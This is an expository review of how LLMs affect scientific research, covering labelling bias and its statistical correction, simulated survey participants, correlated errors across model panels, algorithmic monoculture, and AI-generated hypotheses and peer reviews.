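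| Specificity 0.80 in B | 34% | 34% | None |
| Specificity 0.75 in B | 34% | 38% | −4 points |

In the third row, the LLM still labels 86% of all entries correctly if the groups are the same size, but the benefit of the later start no longer shows. In the fourth, the later start appears harmful. The same errors can also produce a false effect. If 20% of entries in both groups showed low mood and specificity was 0.90 in A and 0.80 in B, the team would observe 26% and 34%. Labelling more diaries would only make the team more confident in this false difference.

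The same problem arises when a model labels images. Sullivan's melanoma network is less reliable on darker skin, so a study that used its labels to compare melanoma rates between ethnic groups could find a difference that comes only from labelling errors.

### How often this happens in real studies

*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested how often LLM labels lead to wrong conclusions. Eighteen LLMs, each with several prompts, produced 13 million labels for 37 tasks from 21 social-science datasets, such as deciding whether a sentence in a party manifesto is economically left-wing. The study then tested 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, once with human labels and again with each set of LLM labels, and compared the conclusions.

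*LLM hacking* means reaching a wrong conclusion because of the choice of model, prompt or settings, whether or not anyone intended it. Unlike p-hacking, it alters the data, so a study can suffer from both.

| Source of labels | Found a difference that human labels did not | Missed a difference | Reversed a difference | Overall error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26% | 32% | 4% | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26% | 32% | 5% | 32% |
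| Llama 3.2 1B | 26% | 59% | 16% | 50% |
| Random labels | 8% | 93% | 4% | 53% |

The overall figure gives equal weight to hypotheses with and without a difference in the human labels. Random labels miss almost all of these differences but rarely produce false positives, because their errors are about equally common in both groups. GPT-4o's labels produced false positives three times as often, which suggests that its errors depended on the group.

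Even when GPT-4o's labels led to the right conclusion, the estimated size of a difference was off by about 40% on average. Higher accuracy reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion but did not eliminate it. In one task, some labels scored 0.93 out of 1 on F1, a common measure of classification performance, and still led to wrong conclusions half the time. Detailed instructions and worked examples in the prompt explained almost none of the variation in errors, although all the factors Baumann and colleagues measured together explained only about 15% of it.

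Not all of these errors are due to the LLMs. Errors were most common when the human labels gave a $p$-value near 0.05, where a second team of human labellers might have reached the opposite conclusion. A non-significant result with human labels also doesn't prove that there is no difference. However, Baumann and colleagues removed entries on which the human labellers disagreed, so unfiltered data are probably harder to label than theirs.

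Someone who wants a particular result can exploit this by trying different models and prompts. For 94% of the hypotheses where there was no real difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a statistically significant difference. For 68% of the real differences, at least one combination produced a significant result in the opposite direction. As with p-hacking, a reader of the published study would see only one combination.

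Researchers often don't check the labels that LLMs produce. Baumann and colleagues reviewed 93 papers on using LLMs for this kind of labelling and found that 85 recommended it, at least under some conditions. More than half of those 85 ignored validation.

### Correcting the labels with a random sample

The team can correct for label errors without knowing what causes them. It has the LLM label every entry, say 5,000 in each group, and asks experts to label a random 200 in each. The difference between the experts' and the LLM's labels in the sample estimates the LLM's bias in that group:

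$$\text{corrected rate} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat{Y}_i}_{\text{LLM labels, all entries}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} (Y_j - \hat{Y}_j)}_{\text{average correction, sample}}$$

Here $\hat{Y}$ is the LLM's label and $Y$ the expert's, with 1 for low mood and 0 otherwise. In the case where specificity fell to 0.80 in group B, the LLM labelled 34% of each group as having low mood. If the samples match the groups exactly, experts find low mood in 30% of A's sample and 20% of B's. The corrections are then −4 points for A and −14 for B, which restores the 10-point gap.

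*Prediction-powered inference*, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, extends this idea to other quantities, including regression coefficients. *Design-based supervised learning*, developed by Egami and colleagues, lets researchers sample some entries at higher rates, such as those that are hard to label. They must know each entry's chance of selection, which can't be zero, and give more weight to entries that were less likely to be selected. Both methods give valid results even if the LLM's labels are badly biased.

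The cost is precision, because the correction rests on only a few hundred expert labels. These are approximate 95% confidence intervals for the gap in the example:

| Method | Estimated gap | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 LLM labels per group, uncorrected | 0 points | −2 to 2 |
| 200 expert labels per group, no LLM | 10 points | 2 to 18 |
| Both, with the correction | 10 points | 3 to 17 |

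The uncorrected interval is the narrowest and doesn't contain the true gap. The corrected interval is only slightly narrower than the one from the expert labels alone, so the 10,000 LLM labels add less precision than a hundred extra expert labels per group would. If the LLM had a sensitivity and specificity of 0.98 in both groups, its labels would add more precision than a thousand extra expert labels per group. The method therefore saves the most expert time when the LLM is already accurate.

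Baumann and colleagues found a similar trade-off. Design-based supervised learning and a related method brought false positives down to the expected rate, but the share of real differences that the analysis missed rose by up to 60 percentage points. The false positive rate was about 10% with only 100 human labels and no LLM, compared with 30% to 40% when human and LLM labels were mixed without a correction. This is partly because an analysis of so small a sample seldom detects any difference, real or not. Whether a team should prefer missing real effects to reporting false ones is a matter of inductive risk.

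The correction also depends on the experts' labels being right. The team should hide the LLM's labels from the experts, since automation bias could otherwise lead them to repeat its mistakes. The team should also hide which school each entry came from. If the experts, like the LLM, mistake a lie-in for low mood, the corrected figures will contain the same error.

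## Values, viewpoints and errors that every user of a tool inherits

Research teams that label diaries with the same LLM all inherit its errors, such as mistaking a lie-in for a sign of low mood. They also inherit its developers' decisions, including those that aren't mistakes. Developers have to trade one kind of error against another, and their training data affect whose experience the tool represents well.

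### The costs behind a threshold

Scientists can never be certain of a hypothesis, so they have to decide when the evidence is good enough. Rudner (1953), in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, argued that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. A chemist needs much stronger evidence to declare that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than an inspector needs to pass a batch of belt buckles. Rudner concluded that scientists make value judgements as part of their work as scientists, and this reasoning is known as the argument from inductive risk.

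Let $p$ be the probability that a hypothesis is true, $C_{FP}$ the cost of accepting it if it is false (a false positive), and $C_{FN}$ the cost of rejecting it if it is true (a false negative). Accepting it has an expected cost of $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$ and rejecting it has an expected cost of $p\,C_{FN}$. Accepting is therefore cheaper when

$$p > \frac{C_{FP}}{C_{FP} + C_{FN}}$$

The threshold is 0.5 if false positives and false negatives are equally bad, and falls to 0.2 if a false negative is four times as bad. Suppose the school team passes worrying diary entries to a counsellor, and considers overlooking an unhappy pupil four times as bad as an unnecessary conversation. If 100 entries each have a 30% chance of showing low mood, flagging them all leads to about 70 unnecessary conversations. Flagging none overlooks about 30 unhappy pupils, which the team considers as bad as 120 unnecessary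 conversations.

A program that picks the more likely of two labels flags a case only when its probability is above 0.5. Everyone who uses the program therefore treats the two kinds of error as equally bad, usually without having thought about it. If an LLM returns only a label, its users can't tell what threshold it applies. A significance level doesn't help either, because a $p$-value is not the probability that a hypothesis is false.

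The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists don't need to accept or reject hypotheses, because they can report probabilities and leave the decision to whoever has to act. The same hypothesis may matter for several decisions with different consequences, so no single threshold can suit them all. The counsellor needs a threshold of 0.2, while the school team mostly needs equal error rates in the early and late schools. A probability for each entry might serve both purposes, which one set of labels can't do.

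This is good advice for people who build tools, provided the probabilities are accurate. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to forecast 568 yes-or-no questions that the forecasting platform Metaculus had already resolved. On average, the models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points. Anyone who applied the right threshold to these forecasts would still have accepted too many hypotheses. Newer models may do better, but users can find out only by testing them on cases with known answers.

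Heather Douglas pointed out in 2000 that scientists face inductive risk long before they have a probability to report. In one of her examples, research on whether dioxin causes cancer in rats, pathologists who examined the same slides of rat liver counted different numbers of tumours because some slides were borderline. Counting these as tumours risks needless regulation, and not counting them risks leaving people exposed to a poison. Someone who labels training data for a diary classifier has to make the same kind of choice about an entry such as "couldn't be bothered with anything today", and that choice affects every probability the classifier produces.

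In *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, Steele accepts that critics found faults in Rudner's argument but defends his conclusion for scientists who advise policymakers, partly by generalising his assumption about the form in which scientists report results. For example, an adviser who must choose between "likely" and "very likely" may have evidence that falls between the two, and she can reasonably ask which mistake would do more harm.

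Jeffrey's proposal therefore lets users set the final threshold, but the earlier choices remain built into the tool. How much those choices matter depends on how many cases are borderline. If nearly every diary entry is plainly cheerful or miserable, any sensible labeller will produce much the same classifier.

### The illusion of objectivity

Messeri and Crockett argue that AI tools embed the standpoints of their developers and training data. They call the belief that an AI tool is neutral the *illusion of objectivity*. Someone under this illusion may believe that an Oracle or Arbiter has no point of view, or that a Surrogate can represent every point of view.

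Messeri and Crockett draw on *standpoint theory*, which holds that people's social position affects what they notice, and that some positions make certain things easier to understand. A pupil who stacks shelves after school would see that a later end to the school day costs her an hour's wages, while a professor designing the study might not think of it. They argue that when most scientists came from similar backgrounds, they mistook their shared outlook for a neutral one, and noticed this only after people from other backgrounds joined them. Standpoint theorists therefore call it "weak objectivity" to ignore researchers' standpoints, and "strong objectivity" to take them into account and treat their variety as an advantage.

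Standpoint theory has serious critics. Louise Antony described a "bias paradox": if every perspective is partial, there seems to be no impartial way to judge one better than another. Others object that women, or the poor, don't share a single standpoint, since members of any large group disagree. Defenders such as Alison Wylie reply that belonging to a group doesn't automatically give anyone better knowledge, and that whether a standpoint helps depends on the question. This version of the theory is more plausible, but less useful for predicting whose view a study is missing.

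Messeri and Crockett also cite evidence that ethnically diverse and gender-diverse teams produce more highly cited papers, and that scientists' choice of topics correlates with their race and gender. The finding about topics supports their argument more directly, since citations measure attention rather than truth. But their warning about Surrogates doesn't depend on standpoint theory being right, because researchers can compare an LLM's answers with those of the people it is supposed to answer as.

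### Simulated participants

In *Out of One, Many* (2023), Argyle and colleagues gave GPT-3 short descriptions of real American survey respondents and asked it how each would vote. Its answers closely matched the votes those respondents had reported in three presidential elections.

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?* (2024), Bisbee and colleagues had ChatGPT play respondents from the American National Election Studies and rate how warmly those respondents felt towards various social groups. Its average ratings were close to the real ones, but its answers varied less than people's did, and regressions on them often gave significantly different coefficients from regressions on the real data. Small changes in the prompt's wording also changed the answers, and the same prompt gave different results three months later.

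Too little variation in the simulated scores would mislead the school team even if the averages were right. Suppose mood scores have a standard deviation of 10 points among real pupils and 5 among simulated ones. The number of pupils needed to detect a given difference is proportional to the square of the standard deviation, so a team that used the simulated scores to plan its study would recruit only a quarter of the pupils it needs.

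An LLM can also predict the average correctly but get the subgroups wrong. Suppose the later start improves mood by 2.5 points for 80% of pupils and worsens it by 2.5 points for the 20% with afternoon jobs. The average improvement is 1.5 points. An LLM that assigned every simulated pupil an improvement of 1.5 would match that average, but its results would not show that one pupil in five was worse off.

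*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar et al., 2023) used American opinion polls to compare LLMs' opinions with those of demographic groups. The gap was about as large as the one between Democrats and Republicans on climate change. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group didn't close it. The models represented people over 65 and widowed people especially poorly.

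More text from such people might not fix this. *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models* (2024) found that LLMs' output was less diverse than their training data on several text and code tasks, and that this was hard to correct. An opinion that is common in the training data can therefore be rare in the answers. The study examined only part of the training data, which are often proprietary.

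The most impressive simulations start from detailed information about real people. Park and colleagues, in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each and gave an LLM the transcripts. The model predicted participants' answers to a long-running social survey 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced their own answers two weeks later. This took about 2,000 hours of interviews, so it doesn't show that researchers can do without participants.

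Hewitt and colleagues tested a different use, predicting how people would respond in experiments. Across 70 American survey experiments, effects simulated with GPT-4 correlated at 0.85 with the measured effects, and the correlation was no lower for unpublished studies. A high correlation means that the model ranked the effects roughly correctly, but it could still have misjudged their sizes.

All these studies used models from 2024 or earlier, so they are weak evidence of how large the gaps are in current models. They suggest that a Surrogate is most useful for choosing which questions to ask people. Using its answers as data requires comparing them with answers from the group in question, and the school team has no such comparison for its missing pupils.

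### How many opinions ten models are worth

Researchers who distrust one LLM often ask several and treat agreement as confirmation. Suppose $n$ judges make errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and the errors of any two judges have a correlation of $r$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (n-1)\,r\bigr]$$

Independent judges would have a variance of $\sigma^2/n$, so the panel is worth only

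$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\,r}$$

independent judges. Ten judges with $r = 0.5$ count as $10/5.5$, or about 1.8. Adding more hardly helps, because $n_{\text{eff}}$ can't exceed $1/r$, which is 2 in this case. The formula also leaves out any constant bias that all the judges share.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine LLMs from seven model families on whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 people. All nine LLMs were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. When all nine agreed, they were right 91% of the time. Their majority vote was right 72% of the time, no better than the best single model and 22 points below what independent judges of the same accuracy would have achieved.

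Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found even stronger correlations among newer models picking the better of two answers. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right more than 90% of the time, but all three made the same error 7.7 times as often as expected by chance. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports correlations for models that checked product data, and *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) reports them for repeated forecasts by the same model.

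| Source | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hossain and colleagues | 10 (five small open models, two prompts each) | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| *SynthAVE* | 21 combinations of model and prompt | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| Kohli | 9 models from seven families | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* | 10 runs of one model | 0.68 | 1.4 |

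A second opinion from another company's model helps less than one might expect. In *SynthAVE*, errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, but Kohli found a much smaller difference, and Hossain and colleagues found almost none among the leading models. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) studied more than 350 LLMs in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when they came from different companies.

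Hossain and colleagues found more independence between strong and weak models, whose errors correlated at only 0.07. Adding five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. But the larger panel was right 91.5% of the time, while GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 alone reached 93.3%. Independence helps little if the extra judges are inaccurate, since even random guesses are independent.

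Correlated votes can also produce false significance. If ten LLMs each compare the same 100 pairs of answers, they cast 1,000 votes on only 100 pairs. For one type of question, Hossain and colleagues found a significant difference in 79% of samples when they treated the votes as independent, and in 52% when they treated each pair as one observation. On mathematics questions, the choice of test hardly mattered.

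### Shared blind spots or hard questions

Models can fail on the same questions because those questions are hard, just as pupils sitting the same exam can without copying. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed Kim and colleagues' data and found that, after allowing for the difficulty of each question, the correlation between models was far smaller, and slightly negative for some pairs.

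However, Jo and colleagues had to estimate difficulty from the models' own answers. If every model has the same blind spot, the questions it affects look hard. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the correlation disappeared, but it returned as they added models from other companies. They also proved that a sufficiently flexible account of difficulty can explain away any pattern of agreement, so every estimate of excess correlation depends on the analyst's baseline.

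One way around this is to measure difficulty without using the models being tested. Kohli used disagreement among people, which explained at most about a third of the panel's shortfall in accuracy. Hossain and colleagues used small models to measure how hard each item was for the leading ones. On their main dataset, adjusting for difficulty left the correlation among leading models almost unchanged, at 0.47. Both measures are imperfect, since a question can be easy for people and hard for every LLM, but together they make it unlikely that difficulty explains everything.

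A team deciding whether to trust a unanimous panel of models doesn't need to know why the models fail together. Their agreement is weak evidence even if the shared failures come from hard questions. The cause matters more when the team asks whether human judges would have been more independent, because humans would also find some questions hard.

### Are human experts more independent?

Kohli estimated that ten human labels were worth between 4.0 and 5.8 independent ones, which corresponds to a correlation of only 0.08 to 0.16. This comparison favours people because he drew the labels at random from the 100 answers to each item, so he couldn't detect dependence between particular people, such as two who had the same teacher. He also defined the right answer as the one most people gave, so a misconception most of them shared would count as correct.

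The screening trial by Gartlehner and colleagues allows another rough estimate of error correlation. Single reviewers missed 13% of relevant studies, and pairs missed 3%. If a pair missed a study only when both reviewers rejected it, pairs with independent errors would have missed $0.13^2$, or 1.7%. The actual 3% implies a correlation of about 0.1.

Spiro reports a larger contrast, with an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of his three LLMs and a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. But he measured each error as the forecast minus the outcome, and the outcome is the same for everyone. Two forecasters who answered "50%" to every question would have perfectly correlated errors without sharing any misconception. His range for people also comes from other research, so it may not be comparable with his figure for LLMs.

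People's errors seem to be less correlated than LLMs' errors on simple labelling and screening tasks. There is much less evidence on whether this holds for harder scientific questions. Experts read the same textbooks and learn from one another, and they have sometimes shared an error for decades. For example, most doctors attributed stomach ulcers to stress and excess acid until research in the 1980s showed that a bacterium causes many of them.

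Users inherit a tool's errors only if they defer to it. Spiro looked for signs of deference in 179 Metaculus questions that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch. Forecasters moved towards an LLM's answers, but once he allowed for their movement towards the truth, the remaining effect was small and not statistically significant. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he observed. Metaculus forecasters were also considerably more accurate than the LLMs, so they had little reason to defer.

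### When a better tool makes everyone worse off

A tool can be more accurate than each of its users and still make their combined judgement worse. Suppose thirty teams estimate the same quantity. If their errors correlate at 0.1, their average is as accurate as the average of 7.7 independent teams. If they all rely on similar LLMs and their errors correlate at 0.5, the equivalent number falls to 1.9. Any single team gains from a tool slightly more accurate than its own judgement, but the average of all thirty improves only if the tool cuts the variance of each team's error by about three quarters.

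*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves a related result about hiring. Algorithmic monoculture means that many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. In the paper's model, two firms choose in random order from the same applicants. Each firm can rank the applicants with its own human evaluator or with a more accurate algorithm available to both. Under two fairly mild conditions, there is always some level of accuracy for the algorithm at which each firm does better by using it, whatever the other does, yet both would be better off if neither used it.

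The same thing could happen to two laboratories that search for a drug among thousands of compounds, only one of which works. Each lab tests one compound, and the lab that chooses second takes the highest on its list that remains. Suppose each lab's own chemist ranks the right compound first half the time, and the two chemists almost never favour the same wrong one. A shared AI model ranks the right compound first 62% of the time and second 10% of the time. These are a lab's chances of finding the drug:

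| | Other lab uses its chemist | Other lab uses the model |
|---|---|---|
| Lab uses its chemist | 37.5% | 34.5% |
| Lab uses the model | 46.5% | 36.0% |

Each lab should use the model whatever the other does. But if both use it, at least one lab finds the drug 72% of the time, compared with 75% if both rely on their chemists, because the second lab gets only the model's second choice, whereas a second chemist would make an independent attempt. With five labs, independent chemists would succeed 97% of the time, so the model would have to rank the right compound in its top five at least that often to match them.

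The paradox disappears if the model is good enough. With two labs, it only has to put the right compound in its top two more than 75% of the time. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (Robert Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos, 2026) proves that, for any number of firms, the total value when each chooses its own source of advice is at least half of the best achievable. The paper calls this reassuring, although losing half would be a lot. The guarantee requires every source of advice to be more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If a source can be systematically wrong about some candidates, the guarantee weakens, and in the worst case there is no limit on the loss.

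A field might avoid some of this loss without giving up accuracy. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research showing that many tasks have several equally accurate models that disagree about individual cases. Standard training often doesn't make use of this variety, so developers would have to aim for it deliberately.

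## Judging ideas and papers with AI

A model's preferences can influence what a field publishes when researchers use it to choose which ideas to pursue, and again when editors and reviewers use it to choose which papers to accept. Even a mild preference matters if it affects both choices. Suppose scientists propose 100 conventional hypotheses and 100 unusual ones of equal quality, and a model helps them choose 60 of the conventional ones and 40 of the unusual ones. If reviewers then rely on a model with the same preference and accept each kind of paper at the same rates, journals publish 36 conventional papers and 16 unusual ones. The unusual share falls from half to less than a third, even though every published paper may be correct.

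### What scientists think of AI's ideas

Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, asked scientists to rate AI-generated ideas based on the scientists' own papers. They collected 121,640 recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. An LLM extracted from each one the puzzle its authors wanted to solve, some factual background and the authors' hypotheses. The researchers discarded any puzzle or background that revealed those hypotheses, then asked 26 LLMs to propose their own.

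In one example, the puzzle is why borrowers who are liable for one another's loans repay more reliably than individual borrowers. The human hypothesis is that group members watch and pressure one another. An LLM receives only the puzzle and the background.

Each author received five AI-generated hypotheses, selected to differ from one another. They rated each hypothesis from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and their own willingness to adopt it. Of the 112,101 scientists invited, 6,749 took part and supplied 25,139 sets of ratings. Participants resembled the scientists who didn't respond in career length, output, citations and past use of AI. But only 6% responded, so people with strong opinions about AI may still be overrepresented.

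The table shows how much each factor changed a scientist's willingness to adopt an idea, with the others held constant.

| Difference | Change in willingness to adopt, in points |
|---|---|
| Idea rated one point more probable | +0.31 |
| Idea rated one point more feasible | +0.13 |
| Idea rated one point more novel | +0.12 |
| Idea 0.1 more similar to the author's own (1 means identical) | +0.13 |
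| Most cited scientist in the field instead of the least cited | −0.16 |

Highly cited scientists rated the quality of the ideas much as others did, but were less willing to adopt them, especially in social science. Social scientists also gave AI's ideas the lowest ratings for novelty, feasibility and probability. Past use of AI made no clear difference.

Scientists also tend to favour safe and familiar ideas. They rated ideas that resembled their own as more probable, which may be sound judgement, since they had often tested those hypotheses already. But they also preferred familiar ideas to others they rated equally probable, feasible and novel, which is harder to justify. These ratings are only opinions, and nobody tested whether the ideas were true or checked whether scientists went on to pursue them.

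### Can a model predict the scientists' ratings?

If an LLM could reproduce these ratings, a laboratory could screen thousands of ideas cheaply. Bao and colleagues gave three LLMs the same questions and scale as the scientists. The correlation with the scientists' ratings never exceeded 0.35, so the LLMs' ratings accounted for at most 12% of the variation in the scientists' ratings. The LLMs placed most ideas slightly above the middle of the scale, and encouraging them to use extreme scores barely helped.

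The researchers also tested how often automated judges could pick which of two ideas a scientist had rated higher:

| Judge | Feasibility | Probability | Novelty |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini Deep Research, rating each idea separately | 41% | 55% | 43% |
| o4-mini Deep Research, comparing the two ideas | 59% | 61% | 61% |
| Model trained on biologists' ratings, tested on biology | 62% | 67% | 69% |

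A coin toss would be right half the time. The first row falls below that on two measures, probably because the LLM often gave both ideas the same rating, which can't match a preference for one of them. Direct comparison worked better, but the LLMs' choices changed when the researchers reworded the question without changing its meaning.

Bao and colleagues compare these figures with human peer review. When one conference reviewer scored one paper above another, a second reviewer agreed 61% of the time. By that standard, o4-mini's direct comparisons were about as good as a human reviewer's. Peer review is only a rough benchmark here, however, because the reviewers scored whole papers, while the LLM had to predict how a particular author would rate an idea.

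### The missing null hypotheses

A null hypothesis states that there is no effect or relationship, for example that a later school start does not change pupils' mood. Bao and colleagues claim in their abstract that no model proposes such hypotheses spontaneously, but their results show only that every LLM proposed them less often than scientists, who did so infrequently themselves. A likely reason is that journals mostly publish positive findings, so the LLMs' training text contains few null ones.

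The comparison isn't entirely fair to the LLMs. The authors wrote their papers after seeing their results, so a team that found no effect could present its absence as the hypothesis, whereas the LLMs had only the puzzle. The program that counted null hypotheses was also trained on sentences written by an LLM, so it may be less accurate on real ones than the 99.5% it scored in testing. LLMs can write null hypotheses when asked, since o3-mini produced a thousand for that training. The problem is therefore how LLMs behave by default, and a researcher can correct it by asking for null hypotheses if she thinks to do so.

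Bao and colleagues also examined 39 million papers in medicine and social science. The share of abstracts with no null claims had been falling, but it rose after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They attribute the rise to LLMs, but a before-and-after comparison can't establish the cause. Even if LLMs are responsible, they may have removed null findings while editing abstracts, without changing what scientists tested.

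To explore the possible consequences, the researchers simulated a field in which study $i$ estimates the true answer $\theta_j$ to question $j$:

$$\hat\theta_{ij} = \theta_j + B_j + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $B_j$ is a bias that the studies share because they use the same AI, and $\varepsilon_{ij}$ is the remaining error, part of which is also correlated between studies. As with a panel of LLM judges, adding studies averages out only the independent errors. In the simulation, greater use of AI produces more studies, but it also increases the shared bias, makes the remaining errors more correlated, and removes more null results from the literature.

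Missing null results distort small effects the most. Suppose studies of school hours have a standard error of 0.7 points and are published only if they estimate a benefit above zero. If the true benefit is 2 points, the published estimates still average 2. If it is 0.7, they average 0.9, and if it is zero, they average about 0.6.

The simulated field learned most when it combined human work with AI. It gained less from AI if it already had many studies, because extra ones then added little. In one comparison, its knowledge score (1 means no error) was 0.47 when null results were suppressed and 0.76 when they were not. The simulation assumes that AI causes all three harms, so it shows only how the harms could outweigh the extra output.

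### How many reviews AI writes

Most of the evidence on AI in peer review comes from the large AI conferences ICLR, NeurIPS, ICML and AAAI, which review papers much as journals do. In *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026), Baumann, Pei and colleagues analysed all 75,800 reviews submitted to ICLR 2026, 21% of which a commercial detector had labelled as fully AI-generated. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) notes that this estimate comes from an industry analysis that was not peer-reviewed. Baumann and colleagues did, however, run their own checks on the labels.

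Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026), in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*, used a broader measure, counting a review as LLM-aided if they estimated that an LLM wrote more than 15% of it. By that measure, about 27% of reviews at ICLR 2025 were LLM-aided, compared with 3% of the papers. The share was 49% for metareviews, in which a senior researcher weighs the reviews and recommends a decision. The two measures differ too much to show a trend between the years, but *Detecting AI-Generated Content in Academic Peer Reviews* (2026) used a single detector and found that the share of AI-generated ICLR reviews rose every year from 2022 to 2025.

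Detectors can mistake polished human prose for AI text, and AI researchers probably use LLMs more than most scientists do, so these shares are a poor guide to other fields.

### How consistent human reviewers are

NeurIPS tested its reviewing in 2014 and 2021 by sending some submissions to two separate committees. According to Baumann and colleagues, other reviewers would have rejected roughly half of the accepted papers. If two committees each accepted a quarter of papers at random, the second would reject about three-quarters of the papers the first accepted. Human reviewers therefore do better than chance, but the decision on a borderline paper depends heavily on who reads it.

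A later analysis of accepted papers found no correlation between reviewers' scores and how often the papers were cited. It didn't include rejected papers, so it doesn't show that they were equally good.

### Agreement, leniency and prestige

Baumann and colleagues had AI agents review 60 ICLR papers. The agents' scores correlated at 0.49 with each other but at only 0.15 with the human scores. GPT's scores averaged 7.3 out of 10 and Claude's 6.1, compared with 4.3 for people. Human scores are noisy, which weakens the low correlation as evidence against the agents.

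The agents also repeated themselves. Claude used the phrase "how does the method handle" in its reviews of 21.7% of the papers, whereas no comparable phrase appeared in the human reviews of more than 1% of papers. Among the real ICLR reviews, the AI-generated ones were also more alike than the rest, but only slightly.

Human scores predicted ICLR's decisions better than AI scores did. Among random pairs of one accepted and one rejected paper, the accepted paper had the higher average human score about 82% of the time and the higher average AI score about 71% of the time. But a typical paper had more human reviews than AI reviews, and averaging more reviews reduces noise. The senior researchers who made the decisions may also have discounted reviews that looked AI-generated.

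Sharma and colleagues concluded that LLM-aided reviews are more generous to LLM-aided papers because those papers are more often weak, and LLM-aided reviews are lenient towards weak papers in general. On ICLR's ten-point scale, LLM-aided reviews scored ordinary papers 0.25 points higher than human reviews did, and LLM-aided papers 0.63 points higher. When Sharma and colleagues compared reviews of the same paper, the 0.38-point gap between these figures fell to 0.10 and was no longer statistically significant. Lenient reviewers may also be more likely to use LLMs, which a comparison within papers can't rule out.

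Reviews written entirely by an LLM were much worse at telling papers apart. When Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o review papers by itself, it gave almost every paper a 6 or a 7, including those that people had rated very poorly. But GPT-4o was stricter than the conference when it was given the human reviews of 230 papers and asked to recommend decisions. It recommended accepting 44, while the conference had accepted 107.

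*Justice in Judgment* (Macharla Vasu, Sheth et al., 2026) tested for prestige bias by changing what LLMs were told about a paper's authors. The LLMs' reviews consistently favoured authors from highly ranked institutions. Hiding authors' identities should remove most of this bias, but many journals reveal those identities to reviewers. Human reviewers also have well-documented biases, but Baumann and colleagues argue that these partly cancel out when a paper has several reviewers, while the biases of a model that the reviewers all use do not.

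### Finding errors and rating importance

The case for AI reviewers is strongest when their job is to find errors. AAAI's 2026 conference gave each of 22,977 papers one clearly labelled AI review alongside the human ones. The system produced all the AI reviews in less than a day, for under a dollar each, and gave no scores or recommendations. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports 5,834 survey responses from authors and reviewers.

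On a five-point scale, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher than human ones for identifying technical errors, and 0.61 higher for raising new points. They also thought the AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and to contain errors. Participation was voluntary and everyone knew which reviews came from the AI, so AI enthusiasts may have raised its ratings.

Biswas and colleagues also tested the system directly by having an LLM insert 783 flaws into published papers and counting how many the system's reviews identified. They compared this count with the number identified when they asked an LLM for a review in a single request.

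| Flaw in | Single request | Full system |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 61% | 76% |
| Evaluation of the results | 52% | 75% |
| Framing of the problem | 35% | 67% |
| Presentation | 42% | 57% |
| Significance, including relation to earlier work | 26% | 45% |

These figures compare one way of using AI with another, not with human reviewers, and they don't measure false positives. Baumann and colleagues cite false-positive rates of up to 35% for error-detection tools.

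A reviewer can catch an LLM's false alarms by checking the errors it reports. If its review claims that the school team's confidence interval doesn't match its standard error, she can recalculate the interval. But she can't do this for errors the LLM doesn't report. The AAAI system missed 36% of the inserted flaws, so a review that lists no errors is weak evidence that a paper has none. Automation bias may still lead her to stop looking.

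If the review claims instead that school hours are an unimportant topic, she can't check that by recalculating anything. The most common complaint about the AI reviews in the AAAI survey's written comments was that they judged novelty and significance poorly. Neither later citations nor agreement with experts can settle such judgements, because citations measure attention and experts' ideas of what matters change. A model trained on the opinions of stomach specialists in 1980 would probably have given a low rating to the theory that bacteria cause ulcers.

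Some journals already use software that predicts a manuscript's citations to help editors decide which papers to send to reviewers. Frangou, Volpe and Fiorillo (2025), in *AI in scientific writing and publishing*, warn that tools trained on past publications may favour established topics, institutions and regions. As journal editors they know the process well, but they give no measurements.

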